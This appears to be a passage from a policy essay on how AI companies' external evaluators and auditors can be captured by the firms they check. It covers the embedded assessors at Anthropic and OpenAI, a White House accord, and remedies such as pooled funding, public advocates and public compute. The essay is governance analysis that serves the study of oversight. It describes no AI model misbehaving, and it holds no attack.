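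METR has no fee to lose, but it could lose the access it needs to do this work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants, and the two groups are too close socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote the essay a month before Anthropic published the terms. The terms offer good protection against censorship, but no law prevents Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

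Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, because they work for the government and have legal powers. Even so, when David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009, he found that its examiners deferred too much to the banks. People who work inside a company learn how it operates, but they may also come to share its views.

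Anthropic pays its second evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. The companies' other business ties may matter more than the fee. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to bring Claude to Accenture's clients, and Accenture said it would train about 30,000 employees to use Claude.

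Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face about evaluation. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates. If Nvidia completes its planned purchase of Hugging Face and its investment in Anthropic, one of Anthropic's shareholders will own one of its possible evaluators.

OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of its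 models, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. An assessor that wants to be invited back has some reason to be lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did.

OpenAI can remove confidential material from the published reports, although a committee of its board can read the full versions, according to 金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看* (2026). The same article says that Goodfire will both monitor the training of OpenAI's models and help improve them, so Goodfire could be assessing its own work. Apollo has the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, which is a useful safeguard. If OpenAI refuses to show Apollo something important, readers can at least learn of the gap.

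Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but says that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right. The assessors are capable and are doing work that outsiders couldn't do a year ago, but the companies set the terms.

### The auditors promised to the White House

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud providers, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from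 the other three.

The accord has no legal force. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish.

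| Overseer | Who selects it | Who pays it | Who can end its work | Who can cut its public report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, old rules | The plant | The plant | The plant | Hardly matters, since plants could shop for a favourable audit |
| Gujarat auditors, new rules | Random draw | Central pool | Not the plant | Not the plant |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Takes no fee | Anthropic or METR | Anthropic, in set categories |
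| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | METR takes no fee | Short pilots, which OpenAI need not renew | OpenAI, for confidential material |
| Auditors under the accord | Each company | Each company | Each company | No common rule |

The accord's auditors have the least protection of the AI overseers in the table. Even Gujarat's failed system gave auditors more, through certification, limits on repeat business and a regulator that received every report. A company could still choose a demanding auditor, because having used a lenient one would be embarrassing after an accident. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can keep auditors honest, especially where there are only a few of them, but add that recent American history suggests it isn't enough.

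Signing the accord also commits Nvidia to less than it might seem to, because the accord covers the training and deployment of advanced models. An auditor examining Nvidia's models under it would have no reason to ask who bought the company's chips or what the company knew about smuggling.

### A common pool for AI auditors

The obvious improvement is to copy Gujarat's approach. If the six signatories each paid $20 million a year into a pool run by a public body, the pool could employ 300 evaluators at $400,000 each. Anthropic's share would be about 0.03% of what it must pay for compute in a year.

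The public body would assign the evaluators, and a second team would repeat a sample of their tests on the same version of the model. This can expose an evaluator who skipped a test or misreported the result, but not a bad test that both teams trust.

Random assignment also needs several qualified groups, and there are few. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor must first learn a client's business, as an auditor surely would here.

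Industry can fund its overseers as long as no company can withhold the money. FERC recovers its costs through charges on the companies it regulates, but Congress sets its budget. An angry utility therefore can't cut FERC's funding, though Congress can. The Commerce Department may soon have to track AI chips around the world with about ten extra staff. A larger budget would probably do more for its independence than any ethics rule, because it could hire its own engineers instead of relying on Nvidia to say what is feasible.

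### Jobs in industry and the need for expertise

An official who hopes to work for Nvidia may avoid upsetting it. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later defended companies had, if anything, been tougher on companies while at the agency.

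The two findings may be consistent, because a patent examiner pleases a future employer by approving its applications, whereas a lawyer impresses one by winning cases. By that logic, the Commerce Department should worry more about the officials who approve chip exports than about those who investigate smugglers.

Federal law already bars former officials from ever representing a company on a specific matter they handled in government, and most senior ones can't lobby their old agency for a year. Longer bans have drawbacks. Marc Law and Cheryl Long compared state utility commissioners and found that those in states with such restrictions were less likely to go into private industry afterwards, as intended, but also had less expertise and served shorter terms.

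The best objection to strict separation is that if overseers could hire only people with no connection to the industry, they would end up with staff the companies could easily fool. This objection is stronger for AI than for electricity because most people who know how to test a leading model learned by working at a company that builds one.

In Gujarat, the auditors who became more honest were often the same firms as before, with the same training and contacts, but plants could no longer reward or punish them. This suggests that an overseer can hire from OpenAI and stay independent, provided that the new employee sells any OpenAI shares, stays off cases involving former colleagues and can't be dismissed at OpenAI's request. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

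Such rules wouldn't remove friendships or a shared outlook. Rotating overseers between companies helps, but some of the knowledge they have built up is lost. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols, so OpenAI recognises the problem too.

### Publishing meetings and drafts

A public record of contacts makes private persuasion easier to detect, but only if people obey the rules for keeping it. California already had rules on private contact between utilities and the officials deciding their cases. Yet in 2014, emails revealed that executives at the utility PG&E had lobbied the state commission over which judge would hear a case worth more than $1 billion. The emails came to light after a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in the city of San Bruno and the city pursued the utility's records. The commission first fined PG&E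 about $1 million.

Most disclosure rules also fail to show how lobbying affects policy. A quarterly lobbying report gives the amount a company spent, and a calendar shows that Jensen Huang met the president, but neither shows what changed afterwards. Congress could make those changes visible by requiring the Commerce Department to publish successive drafts of decisions such as the H200 licence conditions, along with any edits from companies.

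Some of this material would be secret for good reason, and officials negotiating with Beijing couldn't release it right away. They could give it to congressional committees immediately and publish it later. Companies might respond by making their requests by phone. There is little evidence that disclosure by itself changes decisions, so the main reason for it is that it would make capture easier to prove.

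### Advocates for households

Households rarely contest a utility's requests themselves, so most American states pay lawyers and economists at a consumer advocate's office, such as Maryland's Office of People's Counsel, to do it for them.

Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller studied decades of American rate cases and found that commissions allowed utilities lower returns in states that had an advocate. The states that created advocates may have differed in other ways, such as having voters who were angrier about prices, so the advocates may not have caused the whole difference in returns.

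These offices don't need to achieve much to be worth the money. Suppose a utility has a rate base of $10 billion, half of it financed by shareholders. Cutting the return on equity by a tenth of a percentage point saves customers $5 million a year. An office with 20 staff at $200,000 each costs $4 million a year, and it would normally deal with several utilities.

It is less clear whether advocates should fight cases to a ruling or settle them. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that utilities' returns tend to be lower in cases fought to a ruling. But Stephen Littlechild, a former British energy regulator, found that Florida's advocate had won large price cuts through settlements that gave utilities more freedom in how they ran their finances. A good advocate may get better settlements because the utility knows the advocate can fight the case.

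Advocates can't judge a data centre's special contract if they aren't allowed to read it, so the law has to give them access to sealed terms. Chip exports have no equivalent advocate's office, and the people they might harm are harder to identify than a utility's customers.

### A formal role for public-interest groups

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the sociologist John Braithwaite proposed going further. They began by noting that regulators get better results when they deal with the same companies for years, have some discretion and build up trust, but that these conditions are also ideal for capture.

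Their solution, which they called tripartism, adds a public-interest group as a third party. The group has the right to see all the information the regulator sees, take part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and sue or prosecute on the same terms as the regulator. A company that has won over the regulator would then have to win over the group as well. If it did, a rival group could compete to take the group's place.

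The closest thing to a test of whether a third party makes enforcement stricter comes from workplace safety. American workers can choose a representative to accompany a government safety inspector, and unions make that right easier to use. David Weil found that unionised workplaces got more inspections, closer scrutiny and higher penalties. His findings support the idea, although unionised workplaces differ from others in many ways.

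Public-interest groups need money for lawyers and experts. California makes utilities, and ultimately their customers, pay the costs of groups that contribute substantially to a commission's decision. This lets small groups take part. But the commission decides which contributions qualify, so a group that relies on these payments has a reason not to antagonise it.

A group with the right to sue could also delay a power line that everyone needs, or pursue its donors' goals in the public's name. For chip exports, the right to information would be the hardest to grant, because each additional reader of a chip register raises the risk of espionage. The group would need security clearances, which the government can refuse.

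### Separating suppliers from customers

Governments have sometimes reduced an industry's power by barring its companies from a related business. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced, because a railway that owned coal mines could deny wagons to rival mines. A similar law could prevent chip makers such as Nvidia from investing in the AI developers and cloud providers that buy their chips. Nvidia would then have less reason to lobby on rules for AI models, and overseers could compare records from companies that didn't own parts of each other.

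The railway law also shows how such a rule can fail. In 1909 the Supreme Court held that a railway could still carry coal for a mining company in which it merely owned shares. Nvidia's interest in Anthropic is also a shareholding, so any modern version of the law would have to cover shareholdings explicitly.

Power producers that are independent of utilities still lobby, and the evidence that separation prevents capture is weaker than the evidence that it can cut costs. Kira Fabrizio, Nancy Rose and Catherine Wolfram found that power plants spent less on labour and other non-fuel costs in states that were opening electricity generation to competition, often by pushing utilities to sell their plants.

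If Congress passed a broad ban that stopped cloud providers from designing AI chips, it would protect Nvidia from two of its few competitors, Google and Amazon. Both could afford to develop chips partly because their own data centres would use them. A ban on chip makers owning shares in their customers would avoid this problem, but new developers would lose a source of money.

The same principle applies inside government. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the two jobs to different agencies. The Commerce Department now promotes American exports, licenses chip sales and owns part of Intel. Moving the Intel shares to the Treasury would cost little and remove at least one of these conflicts of interest.

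### Publicly owned compute

A government with its own compute depends less on the companies it regulates, and so do academics who want to study AI without asking for a cloud provider's help. But the name of a public programme doesn't reveal who owns the machines:

| Programme | Who owns the machines | Main AI chip supplier |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource pilot, United States | Partly public bodies and universities, partly companies that donate cloud credits | Several, including Nvidia |
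| Isambard-AI, Britain | University of Bristol, with public money | Nvidia |
| JUPITER, Germany | European and German public bodies | Nvidia |
| LUMI, Finland | European public bodies | AMD |
| IndiaAI Mission | Private providers, with public subsidies for users | Mostly Nvidia |

When the American pilot began in 2024, Nvidia promised it $30 million of technology and support, and Microsoft promised $20 million of cloud credits. Researchers benefit from this support, but the donors can decline to renew it. In October 2025 the US Energy Department announced a $1 billion partnership with AMD to build two supercomputers. The department hosts them, the companies supply the machines and much of the capital, and both sides share the computing time. The government gets supercomputers cheaply this way, but it also gains another business partner whose exports it regulates.

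A government that fully owns its computers still has to buy chips from the same few firms, but owning is better than renting. Once Bristol has its chips, Nvidia can't raise the rent or cut off a researcher whose results it dislikes, although the university still needs spare parts and software updates. Judging by LUMI, governments can also spread their orders among suppliers, which helps keep a second one in business.

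Public machines are small by the industry's standards. Isambard-AI cost about £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. If each chip sustained 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the machine would need about 530 days to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which California's heaviest rules for AI developers begin. A government that wanted to train rivals to the leading models would have to spend many times as much, and would join the interests pressing for cheap power and quick permits.

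Testing a model takes far less compute than training one, so a machine of this size is big enough to be useful to an overseer. Researchers can already use it to examine models that developers have published in full. To run Claude or GPT-6 there, they would need Anthropic or OpenAI to hand over a copy, which neither has to do.
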